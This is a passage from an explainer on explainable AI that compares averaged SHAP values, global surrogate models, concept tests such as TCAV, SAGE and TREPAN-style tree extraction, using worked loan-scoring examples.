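# Global surrogate models and concept tests as alternatives to averaging local explanations

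## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with making the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A trained model is a function whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score or a class. Large models contain too many of these numbers for anyone to work out what the function does by reading them. An explanation can concern one output, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant, or the whole model, such as whether it relies on income. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first kind of understanding local and the second global.

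People often explain a whole model by averaging explanations of many single predictions. The average can mislead, for instance when a feature helps some applicants and hurts others. One alternative is to train a second, readable model to imitate the first. Another is to test whether a human concept, such as "striped", raises a prediction. Both alternatives also have weaknesses.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

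Suppose a bank scores applicants from two inputs, yearly income and debt, both in units of $10,000. Its model first computes two intermediate values:

- a₁ = max(0, income − debt)
- a₂ = max(0, debt − 2)

The score is then 2a₁ − 3a₂ − 3, and the bank lends if the score is above zero. The two intermediate values form a layer, and the values they take for one applicant are that layer's activations. Neural networks stack many such layers, often with thousands of activations each. The original model is the one being explained, which here is the bank's.

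Ana earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. Her activations are 3 and 0, her score is 3, and she gets the loan. Ben earns the same but owes $50,000. His activations are 0 and 3, his score is −12, and the bank turns him down.

A gradient lists how fast an output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Ana's gradient is +2 for income and −2 for debt. Ben's is 0 for income and −3 for debt. A small raise doesn't change his output because his debt exceeds his income, so a₁ stays at zero. One can also take the gradient with respect to a layer's activations instead of the inputs, which here gives +2 for a₁ and −3 for a₂.

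An attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. SHAP values, a widely used kind, are based on an idea from game theory. The method starts from a reference applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages those changes over all orders of switching. Suppose the reference applicant earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, which gives a score of −1. If Ben's income is switched in first, the score rises by 2 to 1, and switching in his debt then lowers it by 13 to −12. If his debt is switched in first, the score falls by 11 to −12, and switching in his income doesn't change it. Income's share is therefore 1, the average of 2 and 0, and debt's share is −12, the average of −13 and −11. The two shares add up to −11, the difference between Ben's score and the reference score.

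For the same refusal, the gradient gives income 0 and the SHAP value gives it 1. Neither is a mistake, because the gradient measures the effect of a small raise, while the SHAP value compares Ben with a reference applicant who earns less. If the reference applicant earned the same as Ben, the SHAP value would also be 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices such as the reference point and the meaning of a feature's "absence". They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation.

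An explanation of why the model gave Ben his score is local. "This model relies on income" is a global claim, and even for a model this small it leaves out a lot, including whose scores would increase with a small raise. The raise would increase the score of everyone whose income exceeds their debt, but of nobody whose debt exceeds their income.

### Why people want claims about the whole model

Ben needs to know why he was refused, and a local explanation may be enough for that. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global understanding matters more when the aim is to do science or detect bias.

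Scientific questions are often about what a training method tends to produce. For example, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, relied mostly on local shape. Many researchers had believed that such networks inherently favour texture, a belief that rested heavily on tests that set cues against each other and forced a choice. The 2025 study instead suppressed shape, texture and colour cues. It also found differences between fields, with medical-imaging models emphasising colour and remote-sensing models relying more on texture. In the experiments of *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), networks trained from random starting values came to rely on different features as the training set grew.

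The other motive concerns bias and values. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) want interpretability partly to ensure that models "reflect our values". Models can learn biases that nobody intended. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which learned gender bias from the text they were trained on. Such a bias can exist even if no single prediction looks odd.

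*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in copies of models that predict death or dependency, then had a language model audit them using only queries. The language model also built an imitation of each audited model. On average, the imitation's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome) differed from the audited model's by 0.126, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's imitation. A gap of 0.126 means the odds differ by about 13%. Although this average gap is small, the gap can still be large for a few patients, and a flaw may affect only those patients.

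### Three routes to a global claim

Aggregation combines many local explanations into one statement, usually by averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both of the usual averages, which can give very different results. One is the absolute value of the mean signed attribution, which plays down features whose effects point in mixed directions. The other is the mean of the absolute attributions, which picks out any active feature regardless of direction. If the length of a loan adds 2 points for half the applicants and subtracts 2 for the rest, the first average is 0 and the second is 2. A reader who saw only the first would think that the model ignores loan length. The second shows that loan length has an effect, but not which applicants it helps.

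A global surrogate is a readable model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs over its whole range of inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes building one by choosing a set of inputs, recording the original model's outputs on them, and training the surrogate on those outputs instead of the true answers. The surrogate may be a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a sequence of questions about the input. Researchers were already extracting decision trees from neural networks in the 1990s. The surrogate may also be a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. For the bank, a rule list might be: if debt is above $40,000, refuse; otherwise, if income exceeds debt by more than $15,000, lend; otherwise, refuse.

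Readable models are simple, but the original model usually is not. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as minimising L(g, h) + λR(g), where h is the original model, g the surrogate, L the mismatch between them, R the surrogate's complexity, and λ the weight the analyst puts on simplicity. Most surrogates match the original only approximately, on a finite set of inputs. However, an algorithm for "born-again trees" can turn a random forest, a model made of many trees that vote, into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs everywhere. Even checking whether one tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read.

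The third route starts from a human concept. An image model's inputs are pixels, and few people want to know the importance of one pixel. Heat maps highlight important pixels, but Kim and colleagues point out that each map covers one picture, so a person must look through them all to conclude anything about a class. Their method, TCAV, contrasts a concept set (say, photographs of striped things) with a random set of other photographs. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in a layer's activations that separates the two sets. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class score changes, for one input, as its activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with positive concept sensitivity.

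In the loan model, suppose the CAV for "heavily indebted" is (−0.6, 0.8), which points towards less a₁ and more a₂. The sensitivity is 2 × (−0.6) + (−3) × 0.8 = −3.6, the same for every applicant because only a weighted sum follows this layer. In a deep network, more layers follow and the sensitivity varies from input to input. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity. A score of 0.8 means that the concept pushes the class score up for four in five inputs, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

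### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the closeness of a surrogate's outputs to the original model's on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is closeness to the true answers. Take ten past borrowers whose outcomes the bank already knows:

| Borrower | True outcome | Original model | Surrogate | Surrogate matches model | Surrogate matches truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes |
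| 2 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes |
| 3 | defaulted | default | default | yes | yes |
| 4 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes |
| 5 | defaulted | default | default | yes | yes |
| 6 | repaid | default | default | yes | no |
| 7 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes |
| 8 | defaulted | repay | repay | yes | no |
| 9 | repaid | default | default | yes | no |
| 10 | defaulted | repay | default | no | yes |

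The surrogate matches the original model on 9 of the 10 borrowers, which is its fidelity, and is correct on 7, which is its accuracy. The original model is correct on only 6. The two differ on borrower 10, where the original model is wrong. Changing the surrogate to match it there would raise the surrogate's fidelity to 10 but lower its accuracy to 6.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called the choice between matching a network's predictions and predicting correctly the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and argued that the purpose should settle it. Someone who wants a readable replacement for a network should pursue accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, adds that when the goal is understanding, a surrogate that is more accurate than its model is undesirable, because it may hide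 the model's limitations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin similarly says that an explanation in this sense describes how a model works, not how the world works. A surrogate may correctly show that a bank's model predicts default for people with late payments, without showing whether they do default.

The gap also appears in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but matched the true costs with only 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The network reached 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on them reached 0.78. The surrogate matched the network closely but had not captured what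 made the network good, since a plain linear model predicted costs better than the surrogate did.

When a model controls actions, a surrogate can match nearly all of its individual choices and still fail to reproduce its overall behavior. Bewley describes decision trees trained to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the programs' choices on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A small error changes where the car goes next, which puts it in situations that the tree's training data covered poorly.

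Comparing outputs is nonetheless a common check on surrogates. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that do it. The review also describes computing fidelity separately for each class, which matters when one class dominates. If the bank's model approves 95 applicants in 100, a surrogate that always approves has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing about the refusals.

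### Four questions for any global claim

1. Does the summary hide effects that differ between inputs? An average can do so through cancellation, but a surrogate can too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can have a large average SHAP magnitude and yet a coefficient of exactly zero in a linear surrogate. Their example is a model that responds to the square of a feature, so that high and low values both raise the output and a straight line through the whole range comes out flat. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple surrogates around one input of a neural network and varied the size of the region. In the widest region one feature's coefficient was positive, and in narrower ones it was negative.

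2. Which inputs went into it? The bank's rule list above agrees with the model on every applicant who owes $20,000 or less. It fails on someone who earns $50,000 and owes $30,000, whom the rules accept and the model refuses. Its fidelity therefore depends on who is in the test set. Eshbaugh found something similar with Californian housing data, after training on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both there and in the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Part of that fall may come from the measure, since R² divides the error by the spread of the network's outputs, and a narrow band of incomes can leave little spread. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) handles the problem by scoring surrogates separately at different distances from the explained input and recording how many test points fall at each distance, because that mix weights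 the overall score.

3. Would a rerun give the same answer? Random choices enter every route, through the sample of inputs, the reference points or the random set. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, treat stability as a requirement separate from fidelity. They retrain surrogate trees on slightly different data and count how often two trees agree on whether a pair of inputs belongs in the same region. High fidelity does not guarantee this. When two features nearly duplicate each other, one tree may split on the first and the next tree on the second, with equal fidelity and different explanations.

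4. Does it show what the model uses, or only what goes along with it? Suppose that most high earners own their homes. A surrogate tree could split on home ownership and match the bank's model on most applicants, although that model never receives home ownership as an input. Attributions run the same risk. Sarpong and Commey note that most of them measure association relative to a chosen reference distribution, and become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state. Even the standard proposed in *Regional Explanations* (2026) is lenient here: it rules out credit for a feature only if the feature neither influences the output nor depends statistically on one that does. Home ownership would pass. The opposite error is to overlook something that the model does use. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that simple features, which networks tend to learn first, take up more of the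 variation in a network's activations than complex ones. An analyst who looks for the strongest patterns in a layer may then find the simple features and miss others on which the output also depends.

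## Averaging SHAP values to find which features a model ignores

Researchers often average SHAP values to turn local explanations into a global claim about a model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes SHAP as by far the most widely used explanation method in science, and lists studies that rank features by their average SHAP values. Researchers studying wastewater treatment picked the top 4 of 32 features for a closer look, and researchers studying ageing picked the top 20 of 48. Scientists have been more careful about the bottom of such rankings, where an average near zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

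### The SHAP formula and its average

The loan example compared Ben with a single reference applicant. Analysts usually draw many reference inputs from the data and average over them. Take a model f with d features and an input x. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take the values of a randomly drawn reference input. The SHAP value of feature i is

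φᵢ(x) = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S without feature i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| members. Each bracket is the change in the average output when feature i is added to S. Dividing by C(d − 1, |S|) gives every set size the same total weight, which is equivalent to averaging over all orders in which the features can be added.

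*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies. One of them guarantees a SHAP value of zero to any feature that never changes v. A feature that does change v can also have a SHAP value of zero, if it raises v for some sets and lowers it for others and the changes cancel.

The usual way to summarize SHAP values for the whole model is to average their absolute values over a dataset. Averaging the signed values would not help, because every feature's average is zero if the features are independent and the explained inputs come from the same distribution as the reference inputs. In that case, v(S) averaged over all inputs equals the model's mean output for every S, so the differences in v that make up each SHAP value average to zero.

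### Two models with the same average

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and we compare the models f = x₁·x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

The average output of f is 0 when neither feature is known. It is still 0 when only one is known, because the other is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Adding x₁ first therefore changes nothing, while adding it second changes the output by x₁·x₂. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, x₁·x₂/2. For g, adding x₁ changes the output by x₁/2 whether it is added first or second.

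| x₁ | x₂ | f | SHAP value of x₁ in f | g | SHAP value of x₁ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

For both models, the signed average is 0 and the mean absolute value is 1/2, even though x₁ affects their outputs very differently. Switching x₁ from −1 to +1 always raises the output of g by 1, but it raises the output of f by 2 when x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1.

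The local SHAP values do differ between f and g. In g, the SHAP value always has the same sign as x₁, while in f it is 1/2 or −1/2 equally often when x₁ is +1. This difference is visible in a plot of the SHAP values against x₁ but not in the averages. Other summaries keep other parts of the local results. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a few local models instead of averaging, and the TCAV score averages only signs.

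### A zero average for a feature that the model uses

In this example the mean absolute value at least shows that x₁ matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that it can also miss a feature that affects the output. They describe a two-feature model whose data all lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature along the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on it. They found the model with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program holds the first feature's SHAP values on the ring at zero and maximises the difference between the outputs at two points with the same value of the second feature.

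A smaller case is easy to check by hand. A bank has three branches. Branches A and B make only car loans and branch C makes only house loans, and each branch has a third of the customers. The model's score depends on branch and loan type:

| | Car loan | House loan |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 1 | −5 (no such customers) |
| Branch B | −1 | 5 (no such customers) |
| Branch C | 0 (no such customers) | 0 |

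Suppose a customer of branch A has a car loan. The average score over all customers is 0. If the branch is added first, the loan type is still random, with a 2/3 chance of a car loan, so the average score becomes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−5) = −1, a change of −1. If the loan type is added first, the average over the three branches is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, and adding the branch then raises it to 1, a change of +1. The SHAP value of the branch is the average of these two changes, which is 0.

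The same calculation gives 0 for branch B and branch C, so the branch has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero. But two customers with car loans get scores of 1 and −1 depending only on their branch. SHAP attributes these scores entirely to the loan type, giving it +1 for one customer and −1 for the other, although both have the same type of loan.

The zeros come from the scores of −5 and 5, which belong to customers who do not exist. SHAP mixes the features of different inputs, so it queries the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and training does little to constrain the model's outputs on those combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their examples to behave this way and do not measure how often trained models do, so their result shows that a zero does not prove the model ignores a feature, but not how often a zero is misleading. This matters for audits because,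 as they point out, Slack and colleagues had already exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

### Shuffling the columns

The fix is to average over the impossible customers too. A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution regardless of the other features. Drawing each feature independently from its marginal gives the product of the marginals, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the extended distribution. In the bank example, it covers all six cells of the table. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on this extended set if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature there. The real data lie inside the extended set, so an analyst can safely discard a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout it.

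In the bank example, a house loan at branch A gives the branch a SHAP value of −3, the average of −1 and −5. At branch B the value is 3. Each of these combinations makes up a ninth of the extended distribution, so the branch's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 2/3.

The recipe takes a few lines of code:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that every feature keeps its values but the combinations become random.
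2. Compute SHAP values for the rows of the shuffled table, using that table for the reference inputs as well.
3. Average their absolute values.

The exact formula needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, so most people use KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values with a weighted linear regression. Nobody has bounded how far its estimates can be from the true values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't need such a bound because they prove their guarantee for KernelSHAP's own output, with an extra term for sampling error.

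Exact zeros are rare in practice, but there is also a bound for small averages. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most ε, then some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. This bound is loose. With 10 features and an average of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of up to 0.1. With an average of 0.0025, it is 0.25, which is no better than the error guaranteed by always outputting 1/2.

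The error in the bound is also an average over shuffled rows, so the error on real inputs could be much larger if realistic rows are rare among them. A feature that matters only for impossible combinations of feature values will keep a non-zero average, so the recipe may also retain features that an analyst could drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for discarding features, and offer theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP this way.

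The conditional version of SHAP avoids impossible inputs by drawing the missing features only from inputs that share the known ones. For the bank, it gives the branch +1 at A and −1 at B, and gives the loan type 0, as one would hope. However, like the surrogate tree that split on home ownership, it can credit a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use. Frye and colleagues compared the two versions on a neural network that predicts income from census data. Ordinary SHAP, which can combine "never married" with "husband", ranked marital status well above the relationship feature. The conditional version ranked them equally because they are closely correlated. Which ranking is better depends on whether one wants to know what the network computes or what information its predictions reflect.

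### Disagreement between attribution methods

SHAP is one of many attribution methods, and analysts often run several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but not about differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of the 25 thought were not comparable across methods. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

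Krishna and colleagues then measured these kinds of disagreement for six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

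Averaging does not remove disagreement between methods that measure different things, as the gradient and the SHAP value did for Ben's refusal. For the model f = x₁·x₂, some methods measure the effect of x₁ when x₂ is unknown, which is 0. Others measure its effect when x₂ is known, which is x₁·x₂. SHAP takes the midpoint. The mean absolute values are 0, 1 and 1/2, respectively. For g, all three are 1/2.

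Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove that this holds generally. If two such methods use the same reference inputs, they differ only because of interactions, meaning effects of one feature that depend on another. The other source of disagreement they identify is dependence between features, which separates ordinary SHAP from conditional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey also note that the ordinary and conditional definitions of v match only when the features are independent. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, extend the argument to groups of features, such as patches of pixels. Once no interactions remain between the groups, a single explanation is best by every measure of faithfulness they consider.

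This suggests splitting the data before averaging. The model f is x₁ when x₂ = +1 and −x₁ when x₂ = −1, and all the methods agree within each group. Herbinger and colleagues search for such splits automatically. On hourly bicycle rentals, one of their splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. After up to three successive splits, between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement remained on unseen data, depending on the model and the pair of methods. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes smoothly, capturing it may take so many regions that the result is hard to read.

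Some evidence also suggests that disagreement between attribution methods matters less after averaging. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ranked features by their average attributions under each of five methods, then removed the top features and retrained the model. On two real datasets, no method's ranking was meaningfully better than the others at finding features whose removal reduced accuracy. This is reassuring for someone who only wants a rough list of important features. But different rankings can score equally well on this test, for instance when several features carry the same information, and the test does not measure the direction of any effect.

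Agreement would not prove that the methods are right, either. *Regional Explanations* reports that neither SHAP values nor LIME reliably detects locally important features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. Averaging their outputs cannot recover what the local values missed.

### Importance measured by loss

A defender of global importance scores could accept these points and reply that people have been averaging the wrong quantity. A signed average is uninformative when the SHAP values explain a model's raw output, but informative when they explain how good its predictions are. For each labelled input, Frye and colleagues compute the SHAP values of the probability the model gave the true class. Their averages add up to the model's accuracy (when it picks classes at random according to its own probabilities) minus the accuracy it would have without any features.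 Each feature's average is its share of that gain. If a feature helps on some inputs and hurts on others, these effects should cancel.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) develops this idea into a method called SAGE. A loss is a measure of prediction error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. SAGE redefines v(S) as the reduction in average loss when the model has the features in S, compared with always giving its mean prediction. It then applies the same formula as SHAP. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss. They also equal the average of SHAP values computed on the loss of each prediction, but estimating them directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations.

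This gives the score a clear meaning, which the mean absolute SHAP value lacks. It also makes SAGE useful for finding faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, that feature's score dropped sharply. They also retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and checked whether the summed scores predicted performance. SAGE did best or nearly best on all five datasets, although its lead was small. On the bank data, its correlation with performance was 0.994, against 0.992 for the older method of shuffling one feature and measuring how much performance drops. The comparison did not include the mean absolute SHAP value.

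SAGE does not solve the problem of x₁·x₂. If the true outcomes equal the model's outputs and the loss is squared error, SAGE gives x₁ half of the total score in both f and g, so the scores do not show that x₁'s effect reverses in f.

A SAGE score of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature either. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the true outcome equals x₁ three times in four and −x₁ otherwise. The squared error is 4 when the model is wrong, so the average loss is 1. Always predicting the mean outcome, 0, also gives an average loss of 1. SAGE measures how much a feature improves the model's predictions, so x₁ scores zero even though the model uses nothing else.

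SAGE can also make the opposite error, giving a non-zero score to a feature the model does not use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it desirable in some cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as a defect and proves that modified versions of SAGE avoid it under certain assumptions. Correlation is again the cause, because SAGE's definition uses the conditional distribution. Sampling from that distribution is difficult, so the practical algorithm draws missing features from their marginal distributions, which brings back the impossible inputs.

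### Direction, fidelity and stability beside magnitude

Another defence is to report the mean absolute SHAP value alongside other measures. For the φ-Table of Kim and colleagues, the analyst selects the few features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear surrogate to the original model's outputs using only those features. For each feature, the table lists the mean absolute SHAP value, the surrogate's coefficient with a confidence interval, and how stable that coefficient is across refits on resampled data. It also gives the surrogate's overall fidelity as an R².

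Unlike the averages, the table distinguishes f from g. With all quantities rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient of x₁ is 0 for f and about 0.71 for g, and the surrogate's fidelity is 0 for f and 1 for g. An analyst would learn that x₁ matters in both models but that no straight line describes its effect in f. To learn that this effect depends on x₂, the analyst would have to add an interaction term or split the data.

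Kim and colleagues found a real example in a random forest that predicts Californian house prices. Median income had the highest SHAP average, with a coefficient of 0.78 and a stability of 0.99 out of 1. Average household occupancy came second, but its coefficient was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.07, and its stability was only 0.15. Ranking the features by SHAP average alone would have placed occupancy just below income without showing that its direction was unclear. The surrogate otherwise described the forest fairly well, with an R² of 0.77.

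Across seven datasets, average fidelity ranged from 0.40 for bicycle rentals to 0.98 for power plant output. In the bicycle data, about a third of the top features had no clear direction. In a simulation with known effects, the surrogate always gave the correct sign for features with a linear effect, but it wrongly assigned a clear direction to about 7% of the features that had none.

The confidence intervals may be too narrow because they don't account for selecting the features with the same data. The selection also leaves features with a low SHAP average out of the table. The bank's branch, whose average is zero, would be the last to enter the table unless the analyst shuffled the columns before ranking the features.

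## Extracting decision trees and rule lists: TREPAN and the diabetes-risk forest

A decision tree can exactly describe the effect of x₁ in the model x₁·x₂, which no straight line can do. The tree tests whether x₁ is +1, then tests x₂ in each branch, and its four leaves give the four outputs. Unlike an average, a tree can therefore show which inputs an effect applies to. The hard part is finding a tree that is small, faithful to the model, and the same from one run to the next.

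### TREPAN: growing a tree from a network's outputs

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data because each split divides the examples. With 303 patients, four levels of splits leave about 19 per branch, too few to choose the next split reliably. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this shortage disappears when the aim is to describe a trained network, because the network, which they call an oracle, can label any number of new inputs. Their algorithm, TREPAN (short for "trees parroting networks"), uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on other kinds of model.

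TREPAN starts with a single leaf and the network's training inputs, and it replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. The score for each leaf is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all inputs that end up there and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.
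2. Generate new inputs that reach this leaf, until it has at least 1,000 inputs in total. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, within the limits set by the path to the leaf. Below the test "debt above $40,000", for example, it draws only debts above $40,000 but draws incomes from the whole range.
3. Choose the test that best separates the network's classes among these inputs.
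4. Decide whether each new leaf is finished. Craven and Shavlik require 95% confidence that at least 95% of a leaf's inputs belong to one class. By a formula in Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, this takes 52 inputs that all have the same class.

The algorithm stops when no leaves are left to split or when the tree has 15 internal nodes (branching points), the number in a complete tree with four levels of tests.

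The tests in step 3 can combine several conditions. An m-of-n test is true when at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{income below $30,000, debt above $40,000, a missed payment} is true for any loan applicant with at least two of these problems. A tree with one condition per node needs five nodes for the same test.

TREPAN starts such a test with the single condition that has the largest information gain, which is the drop in uncertainty about the class. Uncertainty is 1 bit when two classes are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The algorithm then adds one condition at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the gain increases. It never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, to make inputs easier to generate.

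Drawing the features separately produces some combinations that never occur, as shuffling the columns of a data table does. Craven tested the effect of the generated inputs by removing them in six tasks. Fidelity fell clearly in three and hardly changed in two. In the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend on each other in known ways, and drawing them separately does not preserve those dependencies.

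### What the extracted trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (the sites in DNA where a gene starts being read), finding protein-coding parts of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the true labels. All percentages are for data not used in training.

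| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

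The extracted trees predicted the true labels more accurately than the C4.5 trees in every task, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the promoter task. A tree trained to imitate a network can therefore be more accurate than one trained directly on the original data, because the network generalises well and can label any number of additional examples.

Fidelity was lower than you would expect from the accuracy figures alone. On promoters, the network and the tree differ by only 3 percentage points in accuracy, yet they disagree on 14.3% of the sequences. Because there are only two classes, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. The network must therefore be right and the tree wrong on about 8.7% of all sequences, and the reverse on about 5.7%. An analyst who used this tree to look for the network's mistakes would miss the ones in that 5.7%.

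Counting nodes also makes the trees look simpler than they are, since one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. In the thesis, where Craven allowed up to 31 nodes, the promoter trees averaged 11.7 nodes but 105.5 feature references. The C4.5 trees for the same task had 7 feature references.

A tree's disagreements with a network matter less when the network's choice was close. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether each car should stop or continue. A tree with only four internal nodes matched about 90% of the network's decisions under three traffic patterns, and most of the mismatches occurred where the network rated the two actions almost equally. This suggests that the tree usually matched the network when it rated one action clearly higher. It does not guarantee that the tree would run the lifts as well as the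 network, since Bewley's driving trees show that rare errors can lead a controller into unfamiliar situations.

### Sampling for each leaf of a diabetes-risk tree

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also labelled new inputs with the original model, but generated those inputs differently. Their main example is a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes, using 384 features such as diagnoses, prescriptions and age. The data came from 578 patients of one healthcare provider.

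The first step is to fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. Features vary independently within each Gaussian, but the Gaussians can have different centres. If older patients tend to have high cholesterol, one Gaussian can cover older patients with high cholesterol and another younger patients without it. The mixture can therefore reproduce some of the dependence between features, which is lost when each feature is drawn separately from its marginal distribution.

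To split a leaf, the algorithm needs inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it. An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (an approximate method, unlike the exact algorithm of the same name), draws inputs from the whole distribution and throws away those that miss the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches the leaf, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues instead sample inside the leaf:

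1. Combine the tests on the path into one allowed interval for each feature.
2. Calculate how much of each cloud lies inside these intervals, and pick a cloud at random with probability proportional to that amount.
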